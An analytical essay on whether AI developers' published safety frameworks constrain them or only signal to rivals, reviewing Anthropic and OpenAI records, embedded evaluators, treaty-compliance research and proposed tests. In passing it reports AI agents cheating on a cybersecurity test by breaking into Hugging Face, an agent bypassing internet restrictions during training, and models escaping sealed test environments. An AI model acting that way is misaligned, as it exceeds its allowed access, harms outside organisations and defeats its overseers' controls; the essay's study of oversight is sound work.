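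Belfield would have companies share some information only with the government. For example, a company might tell the public that its security meets its commitments, but give only the government the details that could help an attacker. It is harder to decide whether to publish training dates. Publishing them would help schools, employers and testers prepare, but competitors might change their own schedules to get ahead. Belfield leaves companies and governments to weigh these effects.

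He also argues that sharing information publicly or with governments, rather than privately among a few competitors, shouldn't raise antitrust concerns. He is probably right about information given only to a government, but the airline and Valassis cases suggest that he is too optimistic about public statements that tell rivals how to respond.

Existing laws provide only part of what he suggests. California and New York both require large developers to send regular confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In New York, the current deadline is 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange such reports securely through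 a platform financial regulators already use. But neither state requires a developer to say when it will begin training. A federal order that Belfield cites required some reporting before training until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Confidential disclosure to a government can't reassure a rival that is deciding whether to wait. The government could help by publishing a single fact it has learned, such as whether a named developer has started its next training run. Rivals would then have something more reliable than the developer's own statements, without learning about its capabilities or security arrangements.

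## Have developers followed their plans, and have rivals responded?

Outsiders have to judge an AI developer's record mostly from what it publishes about itself. They also have to guess what it would have done without announcing a plan, because companies often promise things they already have a reason to do.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. Apple signed a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480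 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

A company could keep a commitment and still score low, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and the researchers gave a zero on any question for which they found no public evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a company may have good reasons for saying little. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, because it gives Palantir zero in the text and full marks in the detailed scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

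High scores can mislead too. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a government consortium, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone shared information about risks there. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if their other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, scored a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

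The study provides little evidence of whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed and none for companies that didn't sign. Every company reported what its models could do, for instance, but companies selling a product would do that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

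A numerical pledge should be easier to check, but only if outsiders can see what the company is counting. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety work, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left the company, said in 2024 that it hadn't kept the pledge. Sam Altman then reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it because they can't see how the company divides its computing power or what it counts as safety.

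### Did Anthropic's safeguards depend on its policy?

Anthropic reviewed its record in October 2024, a year after publishing its first policy, and admitted to several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right about the three-day delay. But it dealt with most of them by rewriting or clarifying the rule, which can improve a company's record of compliance without changing its conduct.

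A more important test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. As a cautious reader of the policy would have hoped, the company didn't wait for proof that the risk was high.

Anthropic had also just made the security standard easier to meet. Under the policy, it already did not have to defend against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and any insider under a state's control. It called this a minor revision. Karnofsky says some people had believed the aim was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but anyone who had planned around the earlier text would have expected more protection than Anthropic promised after the change.

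The best evidence that a published plan constrained a developer is Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without its published policy. He says Anthropic's researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that provide much of this resistance, largely because the policy put them under pressure to find a defence.

His account of security is more mixed. He credits the policy with more hiring and with limits on how quickly data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to copy a model's weights without being noticed. But he worries that these measures took effort away from less exciting work that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He also thinks Anthropic would probably have met the narrower version of the standard without the limits on data.

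The policy had less effect at the next level, ASL-4, whose goals seemed distant and abstract. Karnofsky says the company could either pursue measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He also felt pressure at this level to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds.

Anthropic would have done some of the ASL-3 work without any policy. A company that sells AI to large businesses has good reasons to protect its most valuable asset, and a weapons scandal would badly hurt sales. The policy probably got teams to agree on priorities that would otherwise have differed. If so, Anthropic would still have built filters without it, but weaker ones with more exemptions.

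### The promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It weakened that promise in later versions and then dropped it.

| Version of the policy | What it said about pausing |
|---|---|
| **1.0**, September 2023 | Anthropic will pause or delay whenever it can't comply with the safety procedures for its next level of model |
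| **2.0 to 2.2**, from October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones; it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| **3.0**, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause alone to keep risk low; promises to delay depend on how its rivals stand |
| **3.1**, April 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should |

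Anthropic never paused under the old rule. It judged that its safeguards were ready when its models required them, so the condition for pausing was never met. Nobody can know whether it would have paused if the safeguards hadn't been ready.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had only meant that it drew clear lines, and had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them.

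Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned from the start that it might do so if rivals weren't following similar rules. He was also surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of those promises.

The text of Anthropic's policy allowed for changes, but some employees described the policy in much stronger terms than the text justified. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did well to announce the change before having to act on it. He still wants the company to lose trust, even if the new policy is better, because people had relied on the old one.

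If the critics are right that people relied on the old policy, it was a valuable signal. Habryka says it helped employees justify working at Anthropic and persuaded critics to leave them alone. By his account, these people acted on a belief about what the company would do, as a rival might, and the belief turned out to be wrong. A revocable plan can therefore change how people act without making them better informed.

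Anthropic may find it harder to do this again. Mowshowitz now treats its commitments as statements of intent, though he doesn't think they are worthless. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts its own interests. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is a step in that direction, but it may be too short to count.

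### What Anthropic has done under the new policy

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap replaced the threat of a pause with public goals. The company has launched its research projects, met the jailbreak goal, and completed an internal report on how keeping user data for different periods might improve its safeguards.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that publishing the goals constrained the company. Karnofsky says that when the company set the goals, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was doable. A company that chooses achievable goals should achieve most of them, whether or not it publishes them. Outsiders also can't judge the quality of an internal report they haven't read.

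When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, so it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for the next such model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. This case is revealing because outsiders could check whether a new model required a report and whether Anthropic published it. Anthropic also would have had an excuse to skip the report, because it had concluded that the new model didn't cross the threshold.

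The company also sought outside criticism before its policy required it to. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought couldn't reveal much about the overall risk. This doesn't look like a public relations exercise. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, four months before the new policy, so the reviews would probably have continued without it.

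### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards during development, as well as at release, once a model reaches the Critical level. It also says OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI gave only a small group access to the full capabilities.

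This is roughly the order of events the framework suggests. OpenAI took the possibility of danger seriously before it was certain, and it restricted the model before releasing it. But it named the level and started the release in the same week, which most people wouldn't expect from a company that had said it would halt development. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether its protections at the time were good enough for the Critical level. The framework left OpenAI to define that standard later, so OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

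OpenAI might well have taken these precautions without a framework. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. After that, releasing a powerful hacking tool with only ordinary safeguards would have been reckless, including commercially. The framework's clearest contribution was to give OpenAI a public category for the danger. It also gave everyone else a text to compare with what the company did.

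### The training pauses of 2026

According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a second pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

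The August pause had some connection to a published trigger, because OpenAI already suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it was also a response to the Hugging Face breach. The September pause followed an incident, and the framework's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities rather than its agents' actions. OpenAI seems to have decided on that pause as events unfolded. It then said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Like Anthropic's condition for January, this condition leaves the decision to the company.

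Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered other organisations' systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Two leading rivals held back at about the same time, probably because each had just found its own models attacking other people's computers, rather than because they were coordinating. The incidents gave each company enough reason to pause alone, though either might have paused a little more readily because the other had also stopped.

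### Did rivals copy the frameworks?

A year after Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with detailed ones. By 8 February 2025, METR had listed at least eight developers with frontier safety policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

The idea clearly spread, but Anthropic's example probably explains the first two adoptions better than the later five. The five later adopters had all promised at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework by another summit in Paris in February 2025. They had not followed Anthropic's example for over a year, but they met a deadline that governments had helped to set. The first two adopters, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were also under some pressure, since the first summit in the series took place in November 2023.

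Anthropic's example may have mattered indirectly. Governments could ask for frameworks in Seoul because several companies had already shown what one looked like. But adopting a framework is much easier than holding back a model. A developer can use the same headings as Anthropic and set its own thresholds, so the spread of frameworks isn't evidence that any developer delayed a model because a rival had promised to.

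### The September pledges

The best example of one developer responding to another began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to let independent evaluators work inside the company. According to Huamani and Chan, the evaluators would have offices, badges, company laptops and ongoing "employee-like access".

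*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rival companies responded the same day the essay appeared, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work. Altman went furthest, calling the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would do the same.

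Amodei's essay very probably caused Altman to make that promise when he did. It is less clear how much the essay changed OpenAI's attitude. The day before, Altman had said in an interview that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Legislators were also calling for action after the Hugging Face breach and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of catastrophe. Without the essay, OpenAI would probably have promised something, but perhaps not evaluators with the same access as employees.

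Altman may also have cared less about what he could learn about Anthropic from its pledge than about how OpenAI would look without one. In a coordination problem, by contrast, a company responds because its rival's pledge reassures it. A company worried about its image has to match the rival's announcement, but can save money and trouble by doing less afterwards.

Anthropic's first step drew criticism. The company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that anyone embedded in an AI company should have no other major commercial dealings with it.

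Negotiations with nonprofits were harder. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

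OpenAI took 65 days, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. The details of OpenAI's terms below come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

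| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Models, training data and records chosen for each assessment; no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system |
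| **Conversations with staff** | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak with staff | Largely limited to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though assessors can ask to meet others |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Apollo will publish two reports, with redactions if OpenAI requests them; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

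Anthropic came close to what it had promised, at least with METR. Its other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters also reports that experts question how independent any evaluator can be when the company chooses it.

OpenAI fell well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had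 proposed more. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Both companies had been working with outside evaluators before September, so only part of this is new. A METR employee had spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Two METR employees and another researcher had spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also published a general account of its work with outside testers, saying that their findings helped inform its decisions about releasing models. The pledge seems to have made more difference at Anthropic, where METR's employees went from doing occasional reviews and tests to having desks and laptops.

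OpenAI had other reasons to act by the time it signed. On 29 September it had joined other large companies in a voluntary accord with the White House that included independent assessment of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, when OpenAI announced the four agreements, it said they supported its commitments under that accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. California had also sued OpenAI that week over 80 incidents that the state called a loss of control. OpenAI might therefore have signed similar agreements in November even if Altman had said nothing in September.

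Altman's promise of employee-like access had some influence inside OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked his colleagues why they were having the conversation at all, given what Altman had promised. He says nobody had a good answer. This resembles the friction that Karnofsky describes at Anthropic, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to make OpenAI keep the promise.

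OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues that week for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and one of the others said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni has an obvious grievance, so his account needs some caution. But if other employees believe him, they may tell evaluators less than the agreements allow.

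Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Rivals will therefore learn little from them about whether to believe OpenAI's next plan. METR has more freedom to check such compliance at Anthropic, which says it can't veto findings about its practices. Transluce hopes to carry out a further eight-week or so assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, with information on how test results affect the company's decisions to release models.

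## What evidence would separate signalling from constraint?

An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed nearly all its published plans and still not know whether publishing them had mattered. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten events trigger a developer's plans. The developer does what it announced in nine, the same number as if it had kept the plans private. Its rivals match its restraint in five, two more than if it had acted the same way without announcing anything.

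| | Plans published | Same plans kept private | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer does what it planned** | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | No constraint |
| **Rivals match its restraint** | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Signalling value in 2 of 10 |

Publishing the plans didn't change what the developer did, so its 90% record of keeping them doesn't show that they were binding. Publishing did change what rivals did, which the record doesn't measure.

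A second developer might also follow its plans nine times out of ten, but would have done so only four times if it had kept them private. Publication constrained it five times, even though its record is identical to the first developer's. A third developer might follow its plans six times out of ten, but would have done so only once without publication. It was also constrained five times, although it would rank last of the three on compliance.

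Nobody can observe the middle column of the table. Researchers would have to estimate it from similar events in which a developer hadn't published its plans, and ten events of each kind are too few. If announcements made no difference and rivals always had a 40% chance of matching, the ten events with announcements would still produce at least two more matches than the ten without about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between matching rates of 50% and 30%, at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 93 events of each kind. Collecting them would take decades at a few events a year.

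### The argument over treaties

Scholars of international treaties have argued about the same missing comparison since the 1990s, with many more cases to study. One group had found that governments mostly comply with the treaties they sign, even with little enforcement. It blamed most breaches on ambiguous texts, governments' limited capacity, and economic or social changes beyond their control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

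They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. Orchestras in her district now rehearse 75% less. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and the orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers can estimate this roughly by comparing the treaty's terms with conditions when governments signed it, or with the trend before then. Many treaties that governments kept were shallow by this measure. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when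 the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions that the Montreal Protocol required came before governments ratified it.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. In an example with two countries that start with 100% tariffs, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5% can survive if each country would punish a breach for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut above about 37%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s fits this pattern. Many arms control scholars consider it both the most ambitious arms agreement and the one with the most violations. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

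Some later arms treaties, including the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, required large changes in behaviour but had no provisions for enforcement. But the Soviet political system was changing and then collapsed, so the Soviet Union's earlier weapons programmes are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. An AI developer's past conduct can become just as poor a guide after an incident such as the Hugging Face breach.

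### Did signing change what governments did?

Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement gave political scientists a chance to estimate the missing comparison. By accepting it, a government promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest on foreign debts and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach, so the promise resembles a published AI plan more than most treaties do, although a developer can withdraw its plan.

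Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that signing constrains a government because it then has more to lose by backtracking. She reasoned that the standard is well known, the IMF's regular consultations reveal whether the government is meeting it, and investors can take their business elsewhere if it isn't. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, she estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

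In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data to argue that most of this difference came from which governments signed. Among future signatories, the share that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31% over about the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Even long before signing, governments that eventually signed had fewer restrictions than those that never did.

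Some reasons for signing are hard to measure, such as a government's determination to open its economy. Von Stein tried to remove their influence by modelling each government's decision to sign together with its later conduct. Governments that were more likely to sign than their measured circumstances suggested also tended to impose fewer restrictions than expected, which she took as evidence that the same hidden factors affected both. She estimated that signing would make an average government outside the agreement 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions, and would make almost no difference after that.

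She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments. Qualifying takes effort, so only those that already mean to comply are likely to sign. A treaty that only screens doesn't constrain its signatories, but it can still work as a signal, because investors learn which governments intend to stay open. Her data cover governments' restrictions, not investors' decisions, so they don't show whether investors learned anything. Her explanation also requires signing to be difficult for governments that don't mean to comply, whereas a developer can publish a vague safety plan with almost no effort.

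Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it intends to comply, then face an unforeseen crisis and keep its promise only because its reputation is at stake. They also argued that the treaty might have caused some of the early improvement, since a government that plans to sign has a reason to prepare. The same could be true of the early emissions cuts under the Montreal Protocol.

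Their statistical objections were just as important. They showed that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which made the estimates unreliable. They also reran the model without its correction for hidden factors. A year after a country's last restriction, the estimated effect of signing was 16.4 percentage points without the correction and 12.9 with it. The correction explained only a small part of the gap between 27 and 13. Most of the rest came from other choices, especially how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

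Simmons and Hopkins then compared countries that signed with similar countries that didn't. They found close matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. The matched countries had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years, and were similar in other ways that might reflect a government's determination, such as openness to foreign investment. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could have been slight or very large.

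This method can't rule out hidden differences either. A government that had just decided to open its economy might look identical to its match in four years of earlier data. About a third of the signatories had no close match, and the result may not hold for them. Signing probably constrained some governments soon after they had lifted their restrictions, since both sides found an effect at that stage. The two sides still disagreed about how large the effect was and how long it lasted.

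### Looking inside the developer

The AI industry has far fewer cases than the IMF data, so researchers would have to learn more from each one. They could start by finding out what a developer intended before it decided to publish. Suppose that in January its engineers schedule two weeks of safety tests. In February the company decides to publish a testing plan, in March it promises four weeks of tests, and in June it keeps to that. The two extra weeks could be the result of constraint. If the January schedule had already allowed four weeks, publication would probably have made no difference to the length of the tests.

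The comparison has to start in January because the company might extend the tests in February to prepare for the announcement. It needs budgets as well as schedules, since a manager can schedule four weeks of testing without assigning anyone to do it. The biggest problem is news that arrives between January and June. If an early test in April gives an alarming result, the company might add two weeks of testing whether or not it has published anything. The company could reduce this problem by recording in January what it would do after several possible results and leaving a dated copy with an auditor.

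Managers who know that an auditor will read the January plan may write it to impress the auditor. Rosenstock raises a similar concern, that signals can lose their meaning once people know how others use them. Payroll records and reservations of computing time are harder to fake, because the company needs them to run its business.

Researchers can also look at how the developer behaves when following its plan is expensive. Suppose a developer would privately accept a delay costing up to $50 million, and would lose another $20 million through damaged trust if it broke a published plan. It will then follow a published plan when the delay costs up to $70 million. If ten triggers call for delays costing $5 million, $15 million and so on up to $95 million, the developer waits five times when its plans are private and seven times when they are public. Only the $55 million and $65 million delays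 show any constraint, because the developer would have accepted the cheaper ones anyway and breaks its plan when the cost is higher.

Researchers could therefore learn more from a few events in which following the plan requires a large sacrifice than from dozens in which it requires little. But a trigger that requires a large sacrifice may also involve a more dangerous model, which would give the developer a better reason to wait even without a plan. Researchers would need to compare triggers that involve similar danger but different sacrifices, and note what rivals were doing at the time. Simmons expects investors to tolerate a broken promise when similar countries are breaking theirs, or when a crisis would have forced almost any government to break it. A developer that drops its plan just after all its rivals have dropped theirs may likewise lose little trust, so publication would constrain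 it less.

The dates on which a developer weakens its plan provide another test. Suppose a company spends two months of every year close to one of its triggers. If it weakened its plan at random times, about one in six of those changes would fall in those months, and the chance of four or more out of six changes falling in them would be less than 1%. A cluster like that would suggest that the company rewrites its plan to avoid following it. It would also suggest that the plan constrained the company to some degree, since a company that felt free to ignore its plan wouldn't need to rewrite it.

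A cluster of changes made as a model nears a trigger could have an innocent explanation. A company learns most about whether a trigger makes sense at that point, so good corrections will tend to coincide with convenient ones. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know when staff first saw the relevant test results, who asked for the change, and whether the company also tightened rules it had found too weak.

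### Watching how others respond

To measure a plan's signalling value, researchers need to know what others expected before reading it. Forecasters could predict a developer's conduct the day before it publishes its plan and again the day after, much as economists compare market prices just before and after a central bank's statement. Researchers could then check rivals' schedules to see whether anyone acted on the new information.

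Forecasters should predict the trigger separately from the developer's response to it. Suppose they think at first that there is a 20% chance that a model will fail a safety test, and a 50% chance that the developer will delay if it does. They therefore put the chance of a delay for this reason at 10%. After the developer publishes its plan, they raise this to 16%, which could mean either of two things:

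| | Chance that the model fails the test | Chance that the developer delays if it fails | Chance of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before publication** | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Afterwards, if forecasters learned about the developer's intentions** | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| **Afterwards, if forecasters learned about the danger** | 32% | 50% | 16% |

In the last row, forecasters have taken the plan as a hint that the developer's own tests are going badly. Their inference could change what rivals do, but it wouldn't show that anyone believed the developer's promise. The plan could also change everyone's forecasts without changing any rival's decision. In the earlier coordination game, the loosely worded plan made the rival more confident, but the rival still raced.

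Rosenstock notes that different audiences can interpret the same public signal differently. A panel of academic forecasters may therefore be a poor substitute for the managers who set a rival's schedule. Those managers are unlikely to publish their forecasts, but an auditor could collect them in confidence.

Other news is the main difficulty here too. If a developer publishes its plan in the same week as a serious incident, rivals may slow down because of the incident. A short interval between forecasts helps, but a rival can take months to change a training schedule, and other news can influence its decision in that time. Researchers could ask the rival's managers to record their reasons when they make the change, though managers worried about antitrust lawsuits may not want to write that they were following a competitor.

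### Taking the choice away from the developer

Companies may choose to publish the plans they find easiest to keep. To avoid this problem, a developer could write plans for many small decisions, such as how long to test minor updates, and let an auditor choose at random which to publish and which to keep sealed. On average, the published and sealed plans would then be equally easy to keep.

If the developer followed published and sealed plans equally often, publication would not seem to constrain it. If rivals matched published plans more often than sealed ones, the published plans would have signalling value. But rivals can't match a delay they don't know about, so the auditor should report every delay when it begins, including those under sealed plans. Rivals would then see the same actions under both kinds of plan, and the only difference would be whether they knew the plan in advance.

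The developer could also share a third group of plans with one rival in confidence. The rival would learn as much as it does from a published plan, but the public couldn't criticise the developer for breaking a plan it never saw. If the rival responded to these plans and the developer kept them no more often than the sealed ones, the confidential plans would be working as signals without constraining the developer. Competitors would need antitrust advice before trying this.

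A lottery would work only for decisions with stakes low enough for a company to accept either result. Plans about minor updates may be weak evidence of whether a company would delay its most important model. The company also knows that the auditor will eventually open the sealed plans, so these may also constrain it slightly, and the test would then underestimate how much publication constrains it.

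Laws that apply to only some companies allow a rougher comparison, but with higher stakes. The framework rules in California's SB 53 don't apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, however much computing power they use. Suppose that after the law takes effect, companies above that threshold increase their testing from two weeks to five, while companies just below it go from two weeks to four. The extra week of testing at the larger companies might be an effect of the law.

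Data from that week would reflect the effects of publication and penalties together. Companies above the line are also richer and attract more public attention than those below it, and very few are close enough to the line for a fair comparison. Compulsory publication also makes a framework less revealing, because rivals can learn only from what it contains, whereas a company's choice to publish voluntarily would also tell them something.

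| Test | Data needed | Who holds the data | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier internal plans** | Schedules and budgets from before the decision to publish, and later conduct | The developer, and an auditor if it deposits copies | News that arrives between the internal plan and the action |
| **Expensive triggers** | Estimates of the cost of waiting, made at the time, and how long the developer waited | The developer's finance staff and board | More expensive triggers may also involve more danger |
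| **Late revisions** | Every version of the plan, and the dates when staff saw test results | The public has the texts; the developer has the dates | Staff may only discover that a trigger is badly designed when a model approaches it |
| **Rivals' decisions and outside forecasts** | Forecasts from just before and after publication, and rivals' schedules | Forecasters and rivals | Other news that reaches everyone at the same time |
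| **Public and private disclosure** | Comparable public, confidential and sealed plans, and what each company then did | The developer, its rivals and an auditor | Without a lottery, companies choose which plans to keep private |
| **Legal thresholds** | Testing times, safeguards, revenue and computing power, before and after the law | Developers and state regulators | Companies above the line are larger and face penalties |

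### What each hypothesis predicts

Researchers should write down their predictions before collecting data, because almost any record can look like success afterwards. The predictions below assume that researchers have dealt with the main confounders.

| Test | No effect | Signalling only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier internal plans** | Developer acts as it had planned privately | Developer acts as it had planned privately | Developer is more cautious than it had planned to be | Developer is more cautious than it had planned to be |
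| **Expensive triggers** | Developer gives up at the same cost as under a private plan | Same as for no effect | Developer accepts higher costs before giving up | Developer accepts higher costs before giving up |
| **Late revisions** | Developer ignores or rewrites the plan when it becomes inconvenient | Developer updates the plan whenever its intentions change, so that readers can rely on it | Developer leaves the plan in place and follows it when it would rather not | Developer follows the plan when it would rather not, and readers can rely on it |
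| **Rivals' decisions and outside forecasts** | Neither changes because of the plan | Forecasts improve and some rivals change course | Forecasts may improve, but rivals carry on | Forecasts improve and some rivals change course |
| **Public and private disclosure** | Publication changes nobody's actions | Rivals respond more to published plans; developer keeps all plans equally often | Developer keeps published plans more often; rivals don't respond | Developer keeps published plans more often, and rivals respond more |
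| **Legal thresholds** | Conduct changes equally on both sides of the line | Only the response of rivals differs across the line | Only the conduct of regulated companies differs across the line | Both differ |

The first two tests cover only the developer, so they can't distinguish signalling from no effect. Forecasts and rivals' schedules can't distinguish signalling alone from signalling combined with constraint. Researchers therefore need at least one good test of the developer and one of its rivals. The lottery is the most useful single test because it covers both.

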